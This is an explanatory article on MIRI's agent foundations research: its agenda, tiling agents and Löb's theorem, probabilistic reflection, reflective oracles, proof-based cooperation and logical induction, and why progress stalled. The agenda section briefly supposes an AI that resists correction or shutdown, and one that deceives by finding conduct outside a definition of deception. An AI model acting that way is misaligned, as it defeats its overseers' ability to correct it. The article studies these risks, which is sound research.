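# MIRI's agent foundations research and the explanations of why it stalled

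## What MIRI set out to do, and three explanations of the stall

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. From 2013 to 2024 it employed a handful of mathematicians and computer scientists to work on what it came to call agent foundations. They studied what it means for an agent in general to reason, choose and trust itself, before anyone designs a particular AI. An agent here is anything that models its surroundings and uses that model to pursue goals. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, describes concepts such as intelligence, agency and optimisation as still "fairly fuzzy and undertheorized", and the field as an attempt to make them rigorous.

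MIRI wanted the builders of a very capable AI to be able to base its design on principles they understood. In June 2024 the agent foundations team left the institute, whose leaders no longer expected the work to produce useful results in time. Some of the mathematical work had succeeded by then, but other questions had barely advanced in ten years. Anyone who wants to resume the work needs to know why, because the reason affects whether it makes sense to wait for better ideas, hire more people, or ask different questions.

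### The turn to mathematics in 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000, under another name, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making a very capable system pursue the aims its builders intend, now called the alignment problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in the risks from such systems.

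At the start of 2013, MIRI gave up most of its public outreach to focus on mathematics. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI 2013) divided the open questions about safe AI into "philosophy problems", such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody could yet state crisply, and "math problems", which a mathematician could start on at once. MIRI hoped that philosophy problems would turn into mathematics over time, as complexity had with Kolmogorov and rational choice had with von Neumann and Morgenstern. Good philosophical and strategic work was also hard to buy, whereas a mathematician could take an interest in a crisp problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. For example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, gave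 the further reason that he thought nobody else would make the technical progress.

MIRI planned to run cheap workshops before it hired anyone. The first workshop, held in November 2012 with four participants, had produced a probabilistic logic that partly gets around Tarski's theorem on the limits of defining truth within a language. MIRI expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each. MIRI's *2013 in Review* counted about as much public research of this kind in 2013 as in all previous years combined. So MIRI's early plan assumed that capable outsiders could pick up the problems quickly.

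### The technical agenda

MIRI announced a full research programme, with six supporting papers, in *Our new technical research agenda overview* on 23 December 2014. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues its goals, making it tolerant of its designers' errors, and specifying goals worth pursuing. They gave the most space to reliability because it offered the most questions that researchers could start working on.

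One of these was logical uncertainty, uncertainty about statements that logic settles but nobody has worked out, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner who knows which machine is in the box also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner may have the complete blueprint but no time to trace it through, and the problem is what probability it should then give to each chute.

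Decision theory raised a different difficulty. To choose well, an agent compares what would happen if it took each available action, but a deterministic program will take only one of them, so the theory must define what it means to suppose that the program does something else. For example, such a program might play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, even though the two programs must make the same move.

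The agenda also covered self-trust, under the name "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An AI that improves itself must judge a successor smarter than itself. It cannot do this by predicting everything the successor will do, because then the successor would not be smarter. The natural argument is that the AI reasons soundly and the successor reasons the same way, so the successor reasons soundly too. In formal logic, this argument runs into Gödel's result that a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

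The remaining reliability topic was realistic world-models. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction places the predictor outside the world, receiving one bit after another through a channel. An actual machine is part of the world it predicts. Soares and Fallenstein asked what should replace Solomonoff's theory for such a machine, and how a goal stated in terms of atoms could keep its meaning once the machine's model of physics was no longer based on atoms.

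Research on error tolerance centred on corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it or shut it down, and does not resist or manipulate them. If designers penalised deception, an agent with a reason to deceive would look for conduct that the definition of deception did not cover. Value specification had a similar problem. If designers label scenes of happy people as good and train a system on them, the simplest rule that fits the data may favour human-shaped figures that mimic happiness.

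Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that seemed tractable, that few others were studying, that were particularly relevant to alignment, and that people could not safely delegate to an AI. For example, they left out program verification because an active community already worked on it. They acknowledged that some people saw decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI theory, and that it was unclear whether anyone could fully solve the problems.

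### Why theory was to come first

The case for this work starts with the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified the signal of a nearby computer. If they had run the search in a simulation containing only the features they thought relevant, they would not have discovered this possibility. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that confidence in a very capable system requires an exact statement of the problem it is meant to solve and an explanation of why that particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until such systems exist, but work on the problem statement could begin in 2014. Without that statement, there is no standard of reliable reasoning to check a machine against.

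MIRI used chess as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a program could play perfectly by laying out the tree of all possible continuations and working backwards. No computer can build the whole tree, but later programmers needed the concept. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, came 46 years after Shannon's paper.

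*MIRI's Approach* (2015) makes it a rule to look for what would remain unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler". Suppose you had a computer the size of Jupiter and wanted it to earn a high score from an indestructible box. Anyone with that much computing power would know what program to write. It would treat every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that conflict with what it has seen, favour the simpler ones, and take the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. It would never have to look inside a hypothesis. A program meant only to make as much diamond as possible would have to, because it must find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. Nobody could say how to write that part, and more computing power would not help.

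MIRI made the same argument for lay readers by comparing alignment with rocketry. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015) describes a civilisation that learns to fly before it has calculus or celestial mechanics. Its engineers might get a rocket into space by trial and error, but they would then find that pointing it at the Moon does not take them there. A theorist in that world would ask at what angle and speed a cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth. An engineer could fairly object that nobody will fire rockets from cannons, but would be missing the purpose of the question. In 2018 MIRI published Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which gives MIRI's research topics counterparts in rocketry. A cannonball that keeps returning to its starting point represents self-trust, and an early form of calculus represents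 logical uncertainty.

The analogy relies on hindsight. We know that Moon travel needed calculus and an understanding of gravitation, but the people of the imagined world would not. MIRI granted in the 2015 post that fruitless subjects such as the aether would have competed with them and might have looked just as promising. One reader suggested a less flattering parallel, in which tenth-century Chinese philosophers do safety research for the Saturn V based on fire arrows. The analogy shows that an engineering feat can depend on a theory, but it doesn't show whether logical uncertainty resembles calculus or the aether.

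Supporters also disagreed about how the theory would help once they had it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four distinct cases in the literature and in talks with researchers. The most modest is that the work produces useful insights along the way. A stronger case is that it brings deconfusion, MIRI's word for making a topic clear enough to think about without contradiction. Some supporters wanted a theory precise enough to build at least one safe AI from the ground up, and the most demanding case calls for one that predicts the behaviour of any AI, however its makers built it. The difference affects what would count as success. A theory for building one safe AI is of little use if companies build AI another way, as they have with deep learning, but clearer concepts might still help.

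### A short chronology

Soares recalled in a 2016 public Q&A that he, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein were MIRI's only full-time researchers when they drafted the agenda. New colleagues introduced a second agenda in July 2016, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) committed about half of the institute's research time to it. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight problems closer to existing machine learning, including how a system could notice that its training data didn't settle a case. MIRI intended this agenda for a future in which advanced AI came fairly soon and was developed from current methods. The researchers working on it moved to other projects during 2017, and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) called the work "less obviously tractable" than the institute's other lines of research.

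Meanwhile, MIRI's senior staff had come to expect advanced AI sooner. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* introduced exploratory research directions that the institute would keep private, and its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* explained why nondisclosure had become the default. When Soares wrote in December 2020 that an effort had "largely failed", he was referring to this engineering-heavy 2017 programme. Agent foundations research continued alongside it. In 2018 the team reframed its problems in terms of embedded agency, where an agent is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same stuff. The team left in June 2024 because, according to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky doubted the work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

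Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who was on the team when it left MIRI, divides the history by its leading figures: Yudkowsky until 2013, Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016, and himself from 2017. Nearly all the people changed each time the leading figure did. He still believes all three groups were after the same thing, because different people converge on the subject of agency in general. John Wentworth, an independent researcher with a similar programme, partly disagreed. He thought a general theory of agency was not the main target for most of those years, so MIRI's slow progress is weak evidence that such a theory is hard to find.

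### What counts as a stall

A research problem stalls when people keep working on it but make no progress on its central question. People stopped working on the 2016 machine-learning agenda, so it did not stall in this sense. A problem can stall even while papers about it keep appearing, if the papers settle only side questions.

For a few years MIRI graded its own progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), according to the largest technical result in each area.

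| Area | 2015 result (forecast) | 2016 result (forecast) | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Self-trust | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 |

The researchers scored their own work, and the scores measure the size of each result rather than how much of the problem remains. Repeated scores of 3 in decision theory could therefore equally reflect steady progress or a stall. The scores of 1 for error tolerance are easier to interpret, because MIRI had expected modest progress there for two consecutive years and saw hardly any.

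### Three explanations and two rivals

Research is insight-limited when its pace depends on rare new ideas, so that extra workers add little. If agent foundations was like this, the history of each problem should show long flat stretches and a few jumps, each the work of one or two people, and the jumps should not follow the size of the staff. Forecasts should also be poor, since nobody can predict when a new idea will come. The forecasting record fits. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) says that for 2016 the institute had expected little progress on self-trust and a good deal on error tolerance and value learning, and got the reverse. But if ideas strike people more or less at random, more people means more chances. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, many of them with similar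 assumptions, and wanted more people who started from different ones. The insight-limited explanation therefore predicts little gain from adding people to existing lines of work, but leaves open what a larger number of independent thinkers might do.

Research is labour-limited when its next steps are known but there aren't enough people or hours to do them. In that case, there should be well-posed problems that nobody is working on, newcomers should usually finish the problems they take up, and output should rise with staff. MIRI's own statements are mixed evidence for this explanation. On the agenda's web page, Soares and Fallenstein and their colleagues offered "many tractable open problems" to outsiders eager to begin. Four years later, MIRI wrote that its 2017 programme seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did, and that it could now relax its demand for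 an extremely close fit of "research taste" in new hires. Together, these statements suggest that a newcomer could understand the problems easily enough and still not know what to try next. That is evidence against a plain shortage of labour, although MIRI was recruiting for the 2017 programme when it made the comparison.

Mistaken problem choice is the explanation that answering MIRI's questions would not have helped make real AI systems safe. If it is correct, nobody outside MIRI should be able to use the results. Choosing useless questions does not by itself explain a stall, because people can answer a useless question quickly. It explains one only if the questions rest on a false picture and have no good answer, as with the long search for the aether. Outside use is also hard to measure. MIRI never expected engineers to run its idealised algorithms, just as Deep Blue never built the full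 game tree of chess, so borrowed concepts count as well as borrowed code. A result that nobody has used after ten years may be worthless or merely early. Soares and Fallenstein accepted from the outset that their work might prove irrelevant, but judged it riskier to make no preparation at all.

On the poor-execution explanation, the problems were sound and the researchers able, but MIRI wasted their effort, for example by not writing up results or by losing what departing researchers knew. This is a reasonable suspicion, because MIRI's staff changed almost completely twice. A labour shortage would also leave known steps undone, but hiring more people would not fix poor execution. Evidence for this explanation would be another group taking up the same question and getting further.

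The other rival explanation is that the researchers ran out of time. Some research needs serial time, which adding people cannot shorten because each step depends on the one before. Agent foundations may have moved at a normal pace for hard mathematics and still not had enough years. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 on the assumption that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away; in a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median expectation was nine years. This explanation is close to the reason MIRI gave for the team's departure, and it explains well why an institute would stop. It cannot explain why a problem was stuck in 2016, when nobody had yet decided that too little time was left, so any question that had made no progress for years before 2024 must have stalled for another reason.

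## Can an agent trust its own successor? The obstacle from Löb's theorem

An AI that can rewrite its own program has to judge whether the new version will pursue the same goal. MIRI's 2014 agenda listed this problem as Vingean reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a researcher at Google, had already formalized it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that decide as it does, so that the design repeats from one generation to the next.

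Their agent has a goal G and a formal theory T, which is a list of axioms with rules of inference, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. This restriction makes the question of trust exact, though critics object that no real AI works this way. The question is whether such an agent can prove that it is safe to build another agent with the same theory and the same rule for acting.

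### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for the statement that T proves φ. T can express this statement about itself, because formulas and proofs can be coded as numbers. Löb's theorem holds for any theory that includes PA:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ. This is surprising, because one would expect a sound theory to prove that conditional for every φ, whether or not it can prove φ itself.

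The proof uses a statement that refers to itself. Let ψ be the statement "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Proof-checking is mechanical, so T also proves that T proves ψ. Putting the two together, T proves φ.
2. T can carry out the argument of step 1 itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so T proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is just ψ. So T proves ψ, and by step 1 T proves φ.

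Gödel's result on consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1.

### Why the agent cannot approve its equal

The parent agent cannot work out its successor's actions beforehand, but it does know the successor's rule, so it has to argue from that:

1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves "b leads to G".
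2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will lead to G.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the successor's program. It can't establish the second line in general, because it accepts only proofs in T, and T would have to prove □φ → φ for every φ of the form "b leads to G". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves to be good. The parent could therefore approve a successor only by checking its possible actions one at a time. Adding the second line to T as an axiom that covers all the enlarged theory's theorems would make that theory inconsistent, and an agent using it could prove that any action leads to G.

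A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For a goal of the form "this event never happens", the parent only needs to trust that the successor's theory is consistent. If the event did happen at some step, PA could prove this by calculation, so a consistent theory that includes PA could not prove that it never happens. An agent using PA+5 can therefore approve a successor using PA+4, which can approve one using PA+3. The sixth generation uses PA itself, which leaves no weaker theory in the sequence for its successor. Starting with a stronger theory in the sequence only delays this, and an AI that rewrites itself thousands of times should be gaining mathematical strength rather than losing it.

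Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper gives two technical ways round this. One replaces the tower with an endless descending sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Each proof relies on a condition that the theory can check by calculation, but no theory in the sequence can prove that the condition holds at every step, so Gödel's result does not apply. The agents never run out of successors, but each generation is still weaker than the last.

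The other construction, an idea of the MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein, adds a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom for trusting the theory's own theorems. If the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, then the statement holds for κ − 1. Since κ is never given a value, parent and successor can use exactly the same axioms. The drawbacks are that the goal must still work when κ drops by one each time an agent trusts another, and that κ corresponds to nothing in the agent or its surroundings. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought these methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They also left open how an agent that weighs probabilities, as any agent in an uncertain world must, should decide whether to modify itself.

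### Probabilities in place of truth

Another way to deal with the obstacle is to ask for less than certainty. Löb's theorem relies on the same kind of self-reference as Tarski's theorem, in which a language that defined truth for its own sentences could also express "this sentence is false". *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, replaces the truth predicate with a function P that gives a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. In the excerpt that accompanied MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the four argued that this gives up little, since a reasoner has to treat most meaningful statements as uncertain anyway.

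P cannot know its own values exactly. Take the sentence W, "P gives W a probability below 30%". If P gave W less than 30% and knew it, P would be certain of W and would have to give it 100%. If P gave W 30% or more and knew it, P would be certain that W is false and would have to give it zero. Christiano's solution was to let P know its values to any precision short of exactness:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1, for all rational numbers a and b.

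P can now assign W a probability of exactly 30%. It assigns probability 1 to this value lying between 29.99% and 30.01%, and probability 30% to the value being very slightly below 30%. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once, but does not give a way to compute one.

This was an advance in logic, but it did not give MIRI an agent that trusts its successor. Nobody had a computable version, or a worked example of an agent using P to approve a change to itself. Later notes also found limits in the principle. A parent would want to believe that its own reasoning, which its successor will share, obeys the rules of probability and the reflection principle. The note *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that no such P can assign that belief a positive probability, so a version of the original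 obstacle returns. A weaker principle, which constrains expected values and lets overestimates and underestimates balance out, avoids this limit.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* presents Fallenstein's result that every such P puts all its weight on non-standard models, which obey the axioms of arithmetic but contain extra "numbers" larger than any ordinary one. The sentence W suggests why. P gives a 30% chance that its value for W falls short of 30% by less than any fraction one can write down, and no such gap exists among the ordinary numbers. Logical induction, a later method that a computer can in principle run, also provides approximate self-knowledge. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that its estimates of its own probabilities grow steadily more precise.

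### Reflective oracles

The same kind of self-reference appears when an agent has to predict an equally capable agent. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If each could predict the other, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always switch. If each tries to run the other's program, neither ever finishes. Game theory avoids this by letting players randomise, but it has to treat players as special objects outside the world the theory describes.

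*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) builds the randomness into an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. Given a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number p, the oracle answers whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 more than half the time and then does the opposite. The oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for every program that may consult it.

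An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. It asks the oracle whether a certain program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The program outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the expected utilities of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. If action 1 has expected utility 0.8 and action 0 has 0.6, the probability is 0.6. The agent doesn't have to simulate its opponents, so it can play against agents of its own kind without an infinite regress. When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some oracle produces it.

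An ideal agent can therefore reason without contradiction about a world that contains its equals. However, the parent in the tiling problem lacks the computing power to work out what its successor will do, and the oracle removes that limit by assumption. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) brings the idea somewhat closer to real machines. For some reflective oracles, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. The same paper raises a harder problem, which is that all players must consult the same oracle. The oracle's random answers determine which equilibrium they play, so sharing it gives them a degree of coordination that is hard to justify.

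### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use, which MIRI's researchers developed while working on the tiling problem. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, after each has read the other's source code. Economists in the 1980s found a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program. No opponent can exploit it, but two versions that differ only in notation will defect against each other.

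*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot. When FairBot plays an identical copy, each program cooperates only if the other provably does, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

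Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves C, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so C is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves C, and both programs find the proof and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft.

The formula □C → C has the same form as the one that blocked the parent agent. PA can prove it here because FairBot's rule is to cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation. A proof that a successor's action is good doesn't make the action good, so the parent can rely on the proof only if T is reliable, which is what it was trying to establish.

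The argument also works for two programs that are not copies of each other. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The programs' rules give □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" yields proofs of A and B separately, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate. FairBot can therefore cooperate with versions of itself written in another programming language, and with some that search for proofs in a different formal system.

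FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would score more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argued that this matters because many things in the world act like such a program. For example, a cold virus that doesn't mutate into something worse is in effect cooperating with its host, but people don't try to infect their friends in return. Their PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. It is not the best program in general, because for any two programs of this family that behave differently, some third program cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

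Barasz and colleagues answered "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether rational agents will therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the search for proofs might take impossibly long. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, addressed part of the second problem. A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, so every step of the Löb argument has to fit within that limit. In a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with such limits and showed that they can still cooperate if their limits are large enough.

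Others have since taken up the subject. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a proof-based FairBot and a simulation-based program cooperate with each other. The simulation-based program usually runs its opponent and copies the result, but cooperates outright with a small probability so that the simulation ends. The FairBot argument also appears in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

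### Back to tiling in 2025

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked with MIRI on other problems, pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that more realistic agents, which choose actions by expected utility, might tile without difficulty, but Armstrong did not prove it. Twelve years later, Abram Demski, a former member of MIRI's agent foundations team, was still working on the problem with Hsia and Rapoport, and they presented what they called basic results in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

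Demski and colleagues define trust this way: one agent trusts another if it would not modify the other given the chance. They studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in one step. If the world rewards only outward behaviour, this agent gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could earn as much by choosing a policy that behaves the same way without the modification. They found this result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once has no later decisions to trust.

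An agent that chooses one response at a time has later decisions to trust, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, though it would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times. A tiling theorem for this agent therefore has to assume that such failures don't happen. In their second theorem, Demski and colleagues made the broad assumption that the agent's choices are well coordinated, which comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain.

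The third theorem gets nearer to the original problem. The agent doesn't know what its later decisions will be, but it knows they will follow the same rule as its present ones, and it concludes that it has no reason to modify itself. The proof covers only modifications that change the response to a single observation and do not trigger further modifications. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its best later action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They conceded that this requirement nearly violates the condition that a parent cannot predict its successor.

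The proof also depends on probabilities about the agent's own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggested using the probabilistic reflection of 2013 to handle those without contradiction, but noted that nobody could feasibly compute it. Logical induction is computable, but its early probabilities are close to arbitrary, which is awkward for a decision theory that relies on what the agent believed at the start. They sketched some extra conditions that might help and left the theorem as a conjecture.

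### Ideas, people and the choice of problem

Few people did this work, and the main steps came close together.

| Work | People | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | 2 | Refined at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 |
| Probabilistic reflection | 4 | Central result in about a week, November 2012 |
| Cooperation by proof | 6, after Slepnev | April 2013 workshop; paper in January 2014 |
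| Reflective oracles | 3 | Paper in August 2015 |
| Löb's theorem for bounded reasoners | 1 | Journal publication in 2019 |
| Tiling with expected utility | 3 | Paper in March 2025 |

Seven people wrote the four papers from 2013 to 2015, and Christiano, then at Berkeley, co-wrote three of them. Barasz and Christiano also helped refine the tiling work, according to its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits Christiano with the idea behind probabilistic reflection. Christiano brought the idea to the November workshop. The group spent the week proving that one version after another could not work, and the version that did work came a day after the workshop was due to end. Work on the central question slowed after 2015, and MIRI expected only limited progress on it in 2017.

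This history fits the insight-limited explanation fairly well. A visitor rather than a staff member had the idea that advanced the question more in a week than most of the following decade did, which is a reason to show such problems to more outsiders. The research on cooperation by proof is better described as short of labour. Barasz and colleagues listed open questions, such as what happens with probabilistic programs or with more than two players, that researchers outside MIRI could take up without a new theory of self-trust. The tiling problem also had a clear next task, to find a computable form of probabilistic reflection and an agent that uses it, but nobody knew how to begin.

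Choosing the wrong problem explains part of the delay. Löb's theorem blocks the parent agent because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required it to act only on proofs, and Armstrong's observation gave researchers a reason to drop that requirement as early as 2013. But dropping it did not solve the problem. The probabilistic agent cannot believe in its own coherence, and the expected-utility agent has to know the value of decisions it hasn't yet made, so the difficulty is probably more than a by-product of the proof-based model. It is less clear whether solving it would make AI safer. Game theorists have used the work on oracles and cooperation, but Demski and colleagues wrote that tiling theorems still had "a long way to go" before they could offer significant practical advice.

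## Logical uncertainty: a stall ended by one idea

An agent that judges its successor by probabilities rather than proofs needs beliefs about computations that nobody has run yet. This is the problem of logical uncertainty from the 2014 agenda. If someone has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi, it seems sensible for them to assign a 10% probability to its being a 7, but the standard rules of probability permit only 0% or 100%.

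*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to show why. Let φ be the statement that the digit is a 7. By the rules of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys this rule must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the reasoner must be certain of its negation, by the same argument.

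Bayes' theorem, the usual tool for revising beliefs, does not help here because it describes how to respond to an observation, such as the result of a coin toss. The reasoner has nothing to observe and can only think for longer. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this difficulty in 1950.

### Attempts before 2016

Nobody had settled what would count as a solution, so researchers listed properties that good reasoning should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of them from the literature. Each earlier method had only some of these properties.

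In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined coherent probabilities for logical sentences. Every theorem gets probability 1 and every contradiction gets 0. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their probabilities. These are the beliefs of someone who has had infinite time to think, and the definition leaves open what to believe at any earlier point. Until a program finishes, a reasoner could be certain both that the program will output 0 and that it will output 1, and still end up with coherent beliefs.

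Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 relaxed the rule about implication so that it applies only after the reasoner has proved the implication. The relaxed rule allows a probability of 10% or 90% for φ, because it gives no principle for choosing a number before finding a proof.

Abram Demski's 2012 prior is a procedure that a computer can carry out. Its probabilities approach a coherent set, but they are not guaranteed to be sensible along the way. Being right in the limit is easy on its own, at least for theorems. A program could give every sentence probability 0 and change this to 1 whenever it finds a proof. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but it would never assign one a high probability before proving it.

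Marcus Hutter and three co-authors proposed a different distribution in 2013. They wanted a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a universal claim to approach certainty about the claim. Will Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no program can even approximate Hutter's probabilities. More generally, no computable method can both have a coherent limit and generalise from examples in this way, so any workable solution had to give up at least one of these properties.

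MIRI's own work in 2015 and 2016 produced two partial results. One was an algorithm that passed what Scott Garrabrant called the Benford test. In this test, an algorithm estimates the probability that the first digit is a 1 for each of a series of numbers too large to compute. If the answers look random to every fast program, the estimates should settle on about 30%, the frequency that Benford's law gives for leading 1s. However, it was not clear that the algorithm's probabilities for any single sentence would settle on a value.

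The other result concerned inductive coherence, which requires a reasoner to respect some logical relations before the limit. For example, if exactly one of three sentences must be true, their probabilities should approach a total of 1 even while nobody knows which it is. Benja Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's prior has this property. By the end of 2015, MIRI had one method for sentences that look random and another that respected logic, but none that did both.

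### Beliefs as market prices

The solution treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day, and anyone may buy or sell at that price.

A deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. This process is slow, and the aim is for the market's prices to anticipate its results.

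A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that takes the prices so far, including today's, and gives the number of shares to buy or sell. For example, a trader might compare the prices of φ and the logically equivalent "not not φ". If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, it buys a little of the first and sells the same amount of the second. It can profit from the difference without any information about whether φ is true.

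Traders have to be efficiently computable, meaning the time needed to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their strategies must also be continuous, so a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in the order. The sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" shows why. At 49 cents the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, while at 50 cents it is false and a share is worthless. If a trader bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, the market would have no stable price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must place no order at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

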